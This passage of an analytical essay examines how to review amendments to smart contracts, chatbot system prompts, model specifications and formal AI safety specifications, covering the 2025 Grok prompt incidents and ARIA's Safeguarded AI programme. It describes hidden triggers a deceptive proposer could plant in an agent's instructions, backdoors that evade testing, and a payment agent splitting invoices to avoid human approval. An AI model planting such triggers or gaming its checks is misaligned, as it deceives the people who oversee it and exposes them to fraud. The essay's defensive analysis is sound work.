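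inside D: New(*m*(*s*), *x*) satisfies Q

outside D: New(*m*(*s*), *x*) gives the same result as Old(*s*, *x*)

The second is a conditional equivalence, and it serves as the frame condition for the whole amendment. Suppose the declaration for Proposal 62 had said that rewards would change only in markets with a reward rate above zero. A verifier able to handle the contract could then have returned this counterexample:

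| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Market's reward rate | 0 | 0 |
| Market's index | 0 | 10³⁶ |
| User's index | 0 | 0 |
| User's balance | 100 | 100 |
| New reward | 0 | More than 0 |

Any reviewer could have seen that a market with a rate of zero should not be paying rewards.

A dishonest proposer could make D too broad, as with the formula G for an access policy. If D covers every call to the contract, the second proof succeeds whatever the code does, and the first proof is just as easy to pass if Q is too weak. Voters therefore have to read D and Q critically. A DAO could also require a larger majority or a longer timelock when D includes withdrawals or ownership changes.

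The failed proof against the old specification also helps voters. It identifies the guarantee that the amendment would remove, and the voting page could display that guarantee next to the proposer's description.

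## Grok, 2025: changes to written instructions and their effect on behaviour

A verifier can prove things about a contract because code has an exact meaning. But companies write most of the rules for their chatbots in ordinary English, and nobody can prove how a language model will respond to a sentence. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI had to explain two episodes in which changes to the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, made it behave badly in public.

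Grok replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Its replies depend on its training and on a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. A company can edit the prompt without retraining the model, and the edit takes effect as soon as it goes live.

### May: an edit that skipped review

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo quotes xAI as saying that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI reversed the change but did not say who had made it.

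The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, lists an earlier unauthorised prompt change in February 2025 that led Grok to censor political content.

A reviewer would probably have stopped the May edit, because an instruction to give a set answer on a disputed political topic has an obvious purpose. But the reviewer might not have foreseen that the bot would raise the topic with people who had asked about something else.

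### July: old instructions return

The July failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code that supplies the bot. The update unexpectedly restored "a set of deprecated instructions", according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The next day the bot praised Hitler, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

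The update was live for 16 hours, until about three in the afternoon. xAI says it noticed the problem that morning, so the instructions stayed in place for about three hours or more afterwards.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the result, in which xAI blamed three passages. In the first, it had told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In the other two, it had told the bot to work out a post's tone and context and match them in its answer, and to write replies that sounded human and held the reader's interest.

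None of these instructions mentions Jews, Hitler or politics beyond the phrase "politically correct". A reviewer would probably take them for advice on style, and in most threads they would have worked that way. A bot told to reflect the tone of a thread gives a cheerful answer to a cheerful question about football, but the same instruction requires it to reflect the hatred in a hateful thread. xAI concluded that the bot had prioritized matching the earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

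In the notation used for DAO proposals, τ = ψ(*p*, *s*), the instructions are the payload *p* and the thread is part of the state *s*. The reviewer can read *p* but not the thread, which strangers write later.

The model's training matters too, though Musk and xAI gave different accounts of how much. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. According to Maginative, Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The ablations indicate that the three passages helped cause the behaviour in this model, but they don't show how much its training contributed. Another model with the same instructions might only have been rude. The Decoder was sceptical of xAI's explanation, noting that Musk had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts" and that xAI disclosed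 little about its training.

### Would a review have helped?

In May the review existed and somebody went around it. Enforcing it would have been enough, or nearly enough.

xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the July update. If somebody did, he was reviewing code, and the instructions came in as a side effect. This qualifies the earlier point that a reviewer of a plain-language amendment can read the payload itself. He can do so only if he reads the prompt as the model will finally receive it, which software may assemble from several files. Comparing the assembled prompts before and after the update would have revealed the three passages.

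Even then, he might well have approved them, because they were old instructions that somebody at xAI had presumably once thought acceptable. He would have had to run the bot on hostile threads to see the danger.

### What xAI promised

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make", according to IT-Online. It also promised extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also promised a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

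xAI did publish prompts, and at least one correction. When it released a new model, Grok 4, in July, users who asked for its surname sometimes got "MechaHitler". Fortune (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, searched the internet for one and found the joke about itself. Asked for its opinion, the model looked up what Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt, and Willison found the change on GitHub, including a new line telling Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis".

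But the published prompt history never included the line about offending people who are politically correct, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically on deployment.

The updates then stopped. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026, dates the last one to December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, an independent tracker's page, also showed about six months without a change. It seems more likely that xAI stopped publishing changes to its prompts than that it made none. In July 2026 it released the source code of Grok Build, its coding tool, with the prompts included. According to Willison (2026), that release had no version history, so nobody could compare versions.

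The other two promises are harder to judge from outside. The July update added unwanted instructions to the prompt less than two months after xAI had promised better checks, although those checks were meant for employees who edited the prompt directly. The monitoring may have worked, since xAI noticed the problem within hours, but the bot kept posting into the afternoon.

### Prompts and specifications

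xAI has published instructions for Grok but no detailed account of how Grok should behave. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, distinguishes the two. A system prompt is an input to the model, while a model specification describes intended behaviour and may never reach the model at all. The European Union's voluntary code for AI developers asks for both, and Chan argues that a company should hand over the prompt of every product it builds on the model. He also suggests comparing those prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted, to check that the company really uses them.

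By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found that three of the nine companies it examined published either kind of document in detail.

| Company | Specification of behaviour | System prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "constitution" for its model Claude, rewritten in January 2026 | Published with a change log for its website and apps, without some tool descriptions |
| OpenAI | The Model Spec, in dated versions | Not published |
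| xAI | None | Published, last updated December 2025 |

An outsider can therefore read what OpenAI intends but not the prompt its products run on. With xAI it is the other way round.

A published specification can also lag behind the one in use. Anthropic's public constitution of May 2023 listed 58 principles in about 1,200 words. In 2025 an outsider extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens, or pieces of words, from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic confirmed it was genuine, and the Future of Life Institute reports that the company had used it in training. Anthropic published its new constitution in January 2026, and until then anyone comparing Claude with its public rules was using an old text.

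OpenAI keeps a public record of changes to the Model Spec. Each version has a dated web address, such as the one published on 27 October (OpenAI, 2025), and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarises the revisions. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed more than 1,000 members of the public and then changed parts of the text they had disagreed with.

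### Comparing the texts

Software can mark every word that differs between two versions of such a document, but as with access policies, the number of changed words is a poor guide to the effect. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the Model Spec's top level of authority from "Platform" to "Root" and ranked it above "System", which had previously been its equal. The change required few new words, but it determined which rules nothing in a conversation can override.

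The revision of 29 October 2026 was much larger. According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the company reorganised the guidance around five values, removed most of the detailed advice on style and called the model "GPT" throughout instead of "the assistant". The revision also "adjusts some behavioral defaults". A text comparison would mark every change of name, so a reader would have to pick out the changed defaults from the renaming and rearrangement. OpenAI's explanation helps, but a reader who uses it is again relying on the proposer's description.

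### Comparing the behaviour

The alternative is to run the same prompts under the old and new instructions and compare the answers. This is the nearest thing to a semantic diff for plain language, but it tests only a sample of cases, whereas a solver would cover all of them.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ even when nothing has changed. A tester therefore has to compare two runs of the old version, as well as comparing the old version with the new. If a grader finds an important difference on 4% of prompts in the first comparison and 9% in the second, the best estimate of the amendment's effect is the excess of five percentage points, and the tester should read the answers that account for it.

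The prompts should include many unrelated to the amendment, to test the frame condition that everything else stays the same. A few hundred everyday questions would probably have exposed the May edit, since the bot brought up South Africa when asked about other things. For the July update, testers would have needed threads as well as single questions. They could have replayed the previous day's posts on X and compared the replies. They would also have had to test the whole system, because the code added instructions that were not in the prompt file.

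This comparison is easy with a system prompt, because the tester can keep the model fixed and swap the text. A change to the Model Spec or to Claude's constitution works mainly through training, so a clean comparison would require two models whose training differed only in the document. The amendment then takes effect through a new model, which no one can read as they would read the document.

In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. Newer models comply better in its published chart. OpenAI believes most of the improvement is real, but acknowledges that judging older models by newer rules slightly distorts the comparison. The chart can help show where a model departs from the Spec, but it can't isolate the effect of one amendment, because the models differ in many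 other ways.

OpenAI also gives reasons to expect such departures. Training may lag behind the text or teach something that conflicts with it, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then fail in new situations.

Some effects appear only after release. In June 2025 OpenAI deployed a new version of o4-mini that was meant to "improve the length of model responses". The company withdrew it less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected more answers with flagged content, which readers of that description would not have expected.

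### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers try *n* prompts on the new version and find no bad answer. If the true rate of bad answers is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a completely clean result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one bad answer more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

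*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table applies the bound to a bot that answers a million posts a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate | Bad answers a day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

So even 10,000 tests without a failure would be consistent with a few hundred offensive posts a day. It is also easy to calculate a bound that is too low. If the testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 100 times, they have 10,000 prompts but perhaps little more than 100 independent tests, and the correct bound may be nearer 3%. If the grader recognises only half of the bad answers, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If a statement in a specification has five test examples, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure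 rate of up to 45%, even if the examples were a random sample.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to prompts like those tested. Testing Grok on ten thousand polite questions would have provided almost no evidence of how it would behave in a hateful thread.

### A condition that the proposer chooses

Testing a large sample of ordinary prompts has a fair chance of finding an honest mistake, since such mistakes tend to turn up in ordinary use, but a deceptive proposer can make the hidden effect depend on a condition that ordinary prompts never meet.

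Suppose a company's AI agent handles refunds, and an amendment tells it to approve any request that contains a certain string of eight letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such strings. If each of 10,000 test prompts contained a random one, the chance of hitting the right string would be about one in 21 million. The test would almost certainly find no bad answers, giving an upper bound of 0.03% on their rate. That bound would be correct, but it wouldn't protect the company, because the proposer can send the string whenever he likes. The rate of bad answers could be zero for months and only one in a million on the day he takes the money.

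Anyone reading that amendment would notice the string. A more careful proposer might write "If a message cites a ticket from the migration team, follow the steps in the ticket." This sounds like office routine, just as emergencyStop sounded like a safety feature in the Tornado Cash proposal. A proposer who can create tickets can then give the agent orders. Testers who don't include a forged ticket will see nothing wrong.

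Reviewers can use an amendment's text to decide what to test. Every "if", "when" or "unless" marks a condition, and each condition can have its own set of prompts. Three hundred tests without a failure, all using messages that cite a ticket, bound the failure rate for such messages at 1%, which is more useful here than 10,000 tests that never mention a ticket. The tests still have to include tickets written by someone trying to cheat. The proposer shouldn't choose the prompts or see them in advance, since he could write the amendment to pass them.

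This works only for conditions that appear in the text. When a company trains a model on examples generated from a specification, a dishonest employee could put a condition in the examples and leave it out of the specification. A reviewer could then read the whole amendment and run any number of ordinary tests without finding it.

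## Checking an amendment to a formal AI specification

Hidden triggers are one reason some researchers want proofs about AI systems as well as tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that an attacker can plant a trigger in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know it. It also notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing. The paper proposes "guaranteed safe AI", a family of methods for building systems with a mathematical guarantee about their behaviour. The guarantee refers to a specification, so anyone who can amend the specification can change what the guarantee means.

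### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

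Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills, and the specification limits the chance of paying a fraudster in any month to 0.1%. The world model would have to cover how often forged invoices arrive and how staff respond when the agent asks them to approve a payment. Nobody knows these things exactly, so the verifier can work with a whole class of models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, defines correctness in this way. In symbols, an agent π is acceptable if

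P(harm | π, W) ≤ ε for every model W in the class,

where ε is the agreed limit on risk. Human behaviour is especially hard to model, so the class can include many ways in which people might act, and the verifier has to consider them all.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, meaning no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Plain language that a model interprets, such as a chatbot's system prompt, is at level 2, and a hand-written formula for a limited property is at level 3. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests at levels 1 and 2. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8.

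Reviewers can accept a proof that no human has read, because a program can check it. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof-checking program may need only a few hundred lines of code. Reviewers still have to understand the specification.

### A pair of brackets

Suppose the paying agent has a simpler specification, with three conditions:

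L: the recipient is on the company's list

A: the amount is at most $1,000

H: a human approved the payment

The old rule, L ∧ (A ∨ H), lets the agent pay only recipients on the list and requires approval for anything above $1,000. A proposed amendment, described as "Tidy the brackets", would change the rule to (L ∧ A) ∨ H, moving only the brackets.

| On the list (L) | At most $1,000 (A) | Human approved (H) | Old rule | New rule |
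|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay | Pay |
| Yes | Yes | No | Pay | Pay |
| Yes | No | Yes | Pay | Pay |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refuse | **Pay** |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | Refuse | **Pay** |
| No | No | No | Refuse | Refuse |

The new rule permits five of the eight combinations, including all three that the old rule permitted. Both new combinations are approved payments to recipients who are not on the list, so the whole difference is ¬L ∧ H.

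The list might contain forty suppliers, while the two extra rows cover every other bank account in the world, with no limit on the amount. Under the new rule, an employee who approves a large payment can no longer rely on the software to check the recipient. That employee is the only safeguard, so a thief needs to deceive only one person.

A proof that the agent obeys the new rule would not reveal any of this. The verifier searches for a payment *x* that the agent would make and the new rule N forbids:

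Pays(*x*) ∧ ¬N(*x*).

An agent that obeyed the old rule passes unchanged, because the new rule permits everything the old one did. An agent redesigned to pay strangers whenever it has an approval also passes. Both proofs are correct, and neither refers to the old rule.

If the guarantee is a probability, the amendment can even make the agent look safer without changing its behaviour. Suppose the agent breaks the old rule once in 10,000 payments, and nine out of ten of these violations are approved payments to strangers. The new rule permits those payments, so the violation rate falls to one in 100,000, and it would fall to zero if the rule permitted everything.

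The verifier has to compare the old and new rules to catch the change. An attempt to prove that the new rule refines the old one, as in a contract upgrade, would fail and could produce a counterexample in which the new rule allows a payment to a stranger.

### Versions in the Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could "generate examples of cases where two candidate specifications differ". For the payment rule, one such case would be a stranger's invoice with an approval attached.

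ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, first led by David Dalrymple, set out to put the framework into practice. ARIA expected from the start that people would revise specifications. In its April 2024 call, ARIA wanted stakeholders to be able to "continually adjust the specification" and asked for a modelling language in which a small change to one component would require only small changes to the proofs. In October, a separate call for social scientists and lawyers, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), invited work on how people with conflicting interests could deliberate and bargain over specifications and acceptable risk. According to an earlier version of the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, six teams received funding for this work. An amendment presented as a minor cleanup could undo a compromise that took such a group months to reach.

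ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for software developers, listed version control for world models and specifications, cryptography to protect them from tampering, and screens where people could update a specification after finding a counterexample.

It was less clear how the software should compare two versions. In the mailing-list discussion *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, Dougherty (2024) doubted that world models, or even specifications, have a natural notion of difference. Owen Lynch replied that comparing lines of text might not mean anything, and that he wanted to see which entities and laws a new version had created or deleted. Dalrymple proposed a data structure that records which items belong to which version, but conceded that the method was "still syntactic in some deeper way".

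The programme's current plan goes further. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wants software that merges "structured semantic objects, not text" and reports which constraint a conflicting change would violate. She compares these objects to syntax trees, which record how the parts of a formula fit together. For the payment rule, comparing the trees would show that "or" had moved to the top, with "and" beneath it. That is clearer than a moved bracket, but a reviewer would still have to work out that the agent could now pay strangers.

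Another of Ammann's ideas could close this gap, depending on which proof the organisation requires. The database that holds a specification could reject any change submitted without a proof. It would reject the bracket amendment if the proof had to show that the new rule permits nothing new beyond what the proposal declares, but would accept it if the proof only had to show that the agent obeys the new rule.

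### A combined procedure

Two recent designs contain parts of a fuller check. *The Missing Layer* (2026) describes CARMA, a prototype that checks an AI agent's tool calls against a specification. CARMA links each decision to the version of the specification that authorised it, and each version to the review that approved it. After an incident, an investigator could use these links to find out who approved the rule. But the links don't show what a new version permits, and the prototype has not yet been tested.

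*The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) applies a similar idea to software development. A coding agent proposes a change to the specification, a program checks the change against the evidence, and a human approves only the "contract-level lines", which affect how a component behaves towards the rest of the system. This saves the reviewer time, but the software must sort the lines correctly. If it treated the payment rule as an internal detail, no human would see the change to its brackets.

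The procedure below combines methods from contract upgrades, access policies and the cases of substituted code. No published system appears to include all of its steps, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

| Step | Result for the payment amendment |
|---|---|
| Fix by hash everything the rule's meaning depends on | One fingerprint covers both rules, their definitions, the world model and the verifier |
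| Compute the difference | Approved payments to recipients off the list become possible, and no permission disappears |
| Prove that nothing undeclared has changed | The proof fails, because the proposer declared no change in behaviour |
| Write the description from the computed difference | "If a human approves, the agent may now pay recipients who are not on the list, in any amount" |
| Repeat the check at activation | The software compares the amendment with the rule in force that day |

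The hash has to cover the definitions because someone could redefine "on the list" to include any valid bank account without changing the formula. Dougherty suggested a lockfile for world models, a list that records the exact version of each component and of everything it depends on. He also relayed an objection that some models use live data, such as the current inflation rate, and so have no fixed version to record.

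The supplier list, like the groups in an access policy, can change while the rule stays the same. Hashing its contents would require an amendment for every new supplier. A reasonable compromise is to hash the procedure for adding suppliers, including who may do it, and to prove that the comparison holds whatever the list contains. The bracket amendment would fail that test too, because some recipients will always be off the list.

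A solver can easily compute the difference between the old and new specifications when a rule gives a yes or no for each payment, but limits on probability are harder to compare. If an amendment raises the permitted monthly chance of fraud from 0.1% to 0.2%, the new specification allows agents that the old one would have rejected, such as one with a 0.15% chance of paying a fraudster, even though no particular payment becomes permissible. The software could show reviewers such an agent and the mistakes it makes, but finding one may be difficult, and which agents qualify depends on the world model.

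As with a contract upgrade, an honest proposer can declare the intended difference, here ¬L ∧ H, and reviewers can debate whether the change is wise. The proposer can give reasons in his own words, but the software should display them separately from the description it computes.

The check has to run again at activation because another amendment may have taken effect since the vote. Suppose the rule is "recipient on the list AND amount at most $1,000", and the company approves two amendments in the same week. One deletes the list condition so that the agent can pay anyone up to $1,000. The other deletes the limit so that the agent can pay listed recipients any amount. If the software applies both deletions, the rule has no conditions left, and the agent can pay any amount to anyone.

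| Payment | Original | List condition deleted | Limit deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 to a supplier on the list | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| $500 to a stranger | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| $50,000 to a supplier on the list | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| $50,000 to a stranger | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | **Pay** |

Each amendment could have passed an honest check on the day of its vote. A merge tool might not report a conflict, since the two deletions affect different parts of the formula. A comparison at activation would reveal the large payment to a stranger, which neither description mentioned.

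As a related safeguard, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. An organisation could run the comparison at each renewal, which would also catch changes that nobody had submitted as amendments.

### From a formula to a sentence

Reviewers who can't read logic will rely on the software's English translation of a formula, which can lose the formula's meaning. The software could translate both payment rules as "Pay if the recipient is on the list and the amount is at most $1,000 or a human approved." Some readers will take approval as an alternative to the limit alone, and others as an alternative to both conditions.

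The obvious check is a round trip, in which one program translates the formula into English, another translates the English back into a formula, and a solver tests whether the result is equivalent to the original. Dalrymple and colleagues mention translation in both directions, but for other purposes. They suggest favouring world models that software can convert into natural language and back with little error, and describe using similar round trips to train translators of mathematics.

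"Little error" is too loose a standard for an amendment, because moving one pair of brackets barely changes the text but can change the rule's meaning. The formula translated back from English must be logically equivalent to the original. Even this test can miss an ambiguity, since the two translation programs may share a convention. If both group "and" before "or", they will turn (L ∧ A) ∨ H into an ambiguous sentence and then recover the original formula, but a reader who groups the words differently will still misunderstand the rule.

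The training method that Dalrymple and colleagues describe would also need care if applied to specifications. Under this method, a translated statement can count as correct if a program proves it and it is as useful in other proofs as the original. This makes some sense in mathematics, where a careless translation often produces a false statement that nobody can prove. But a careless translation of a safety rule may produce a weaker rule, which is easier for an agent to satisfy. Rewarding translations that lead to successful proofs could therefore favour (L ∧ A) ∨ H over L ∧ (A ∨ H).

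It would be safer to avoid sentences that mix "and" with "or". The software can describe the difference as a list of cases, each with its conditions joined only by "and":

- The agent may now pay if the recipient is not on the list and a human approved.

Fixed templates can produce such lines without a language model, but the output, like Margrave's lists of permissions, can become too long. A difference that involves twenty conditions could, in the worst case, need more than half a million lines.

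Before voting, reviewers could also test their understanding by saying whether the new rule permits each of a few sample payments. Anyone who had read the bracket amendment as harmless would answer "refuse" for an approved payment to a stranger, and the software would show that the new rule permits it. The samples should include cases where the old and new rules differ, since a random selection might miss them.

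### When the notation misleads

A reviewer who can read logic still sees only what the software displays. A proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them, stores a formula as a tree and converts it to text for the screen. If the conversion drops the brackets from L ∧ (A ∨ H), the screen shows

L ∧ A ∨ H.

By the usual convention, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so a logician will read this as (L ∧ A) ∨ H. The program has proved something about one rule while displaying another. Computer scientists call a system Pollack-inconsistent if it prints a formula in a form that it would parse as a different formula. The term is named after Randy Pollack, who studied when people should believe a machine-checked proof.

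The standard test is to feed the printed text back into the program and compare the trees. This detects the missing brackets, but it may not catch a proposer who supplies his own notation. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, lets users define new symbols and change how formulas look. Suppose a proposer's file makes ∧ stand for "or" and ∨ for "and". The program would use the same definitions to print and read both symbols, so the trees would match, but readers would get the wrong meaning. The display should therefore use a fixed notation that proposers can't change, and the hash should cover it.

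Lookalike symbols are another risk. Two conditions could have names that differ only in a Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а". The Tornado Cash proposal of 2026 allegedly contained a similar trick, a lookalike address. A program can tell the two names apart if it numbers each definition or links every name to its definition.

Some checking tools for Lean compare the internal form of a finished theorem with that of a trusted reference copy, and list any axioms the proof assumes. This stops a proposer from proving an easier theorem under the original's name, or adding an axiom that makes the proof trivial. Somebody still has to decide whether the reference copy expresses what the organisation wants.

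A few hundred lines of code can check a proof, but separate software displays the specification to reviewers. At Bybit, the contracts correctly carried out an instruction that the signers' web page had misrepresented. A perfect verifier with a faulty display could fail in the same way. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and their assumptions as machines take over the proofs, and she wants tools that show reviewers edge cases and counterexamples. Such examples would help because a concrete payment is harder to misread than a formula, but reviewers would still have to trust the screen that displays them.

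### Can a specification capture harm?

Even a faithful display is of limited use if the specification leaves out the harm that matters. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an outside review of research on the approach, notes that it "does require that we solve ontology", meaning that someone has to connect the symbols in a formula to the things they stand for. In the payment rule, H is a field set to "true". That could mean that a manager phoned the supplier, a tired employee clicked a button, or a thief had the employee's password.

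Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty when they ask how to formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable proxy for harm may work in normal conditions but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

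The payment rule is a proxy of this kind. A company wants the agent to pay only what it owes, but the rule checks only the list, the amount and the approval. An agent under pressure to clear bills quickly could split a $5,000 invoice from a listed supplier into five payments of $1,000 to avoid asking for approval. Each payment satisfies both the old rule and the new one, so the comparison would not detect the split.

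The proponents reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so the problem is not unique to theirs. That is a fair reply to people who would train a system on a numerical reward, but less convincing to those who prefer to keep a human in charge, since a good manager can recognise a suspicious invoice without having defined one in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues also point to narrower tasks that are easier to specify, such as building DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

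Critics raise a similar doubt about world models, that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step. If the verifier has proved that an agent is safe for *n* steps in the model, the chance that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − δ)ⁿ.

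With an error rate of one in 1,000, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%. Reaching 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. The formula makes the uncertainty explicit, but someone has to justify the value of δ. That probably means comparing the model's predictions with events, so the earlier concern that future events may differ from past ones applies here too.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This seems right, but people might not be able to read the model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity, so they let the model include many possible behaviours without saying which are likely. But if the model allows staff to approve anything, no agent that relies on approvals can keep the risk of fraud below 0.1%,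 and the verifier will reject every useful design. Someone must then exclude some behaviours as unrealistic, and a later amendment could exclude more.

Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, since outsiders can then dispute them, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

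Formal proofs have worked in practice for some software. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware. The proofs seem to have held within their assumptions, and attackers looked for a way around them.

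The programme has become less ambitious about controlling advanced AI since 2024. It originally planned to show that powerful AI could operate through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks another AI's actions against a specification, and to build agreement that such AI should be deployed only this way. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes Dalrymple as saying that the science needed to make advanced systems reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He recommended controlling and limiting the damage as the next best option.

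ARIA also cancelled an £18 million project to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to tools for modelling and proof. The change implies that the original plan was too slow, but not that the mathematics had failed.

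Under Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, the programme concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One aim is to contain AI agents. According to the programme's funding page, a separate team will attack each verified system from the latest funding call. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because it is much easier to specify that a program must not leak a password than that a chatbot must not harm anyone.

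An organisation can compare two versions of a specification without settling this dispute. For example, a solver can show that the bracket amendment lets the agent pay strangers, even if nobody has defined fraud. To judge how much more fraud would follow, reviewers need a good world model or someone who knows how carefully the staff check what they approve.
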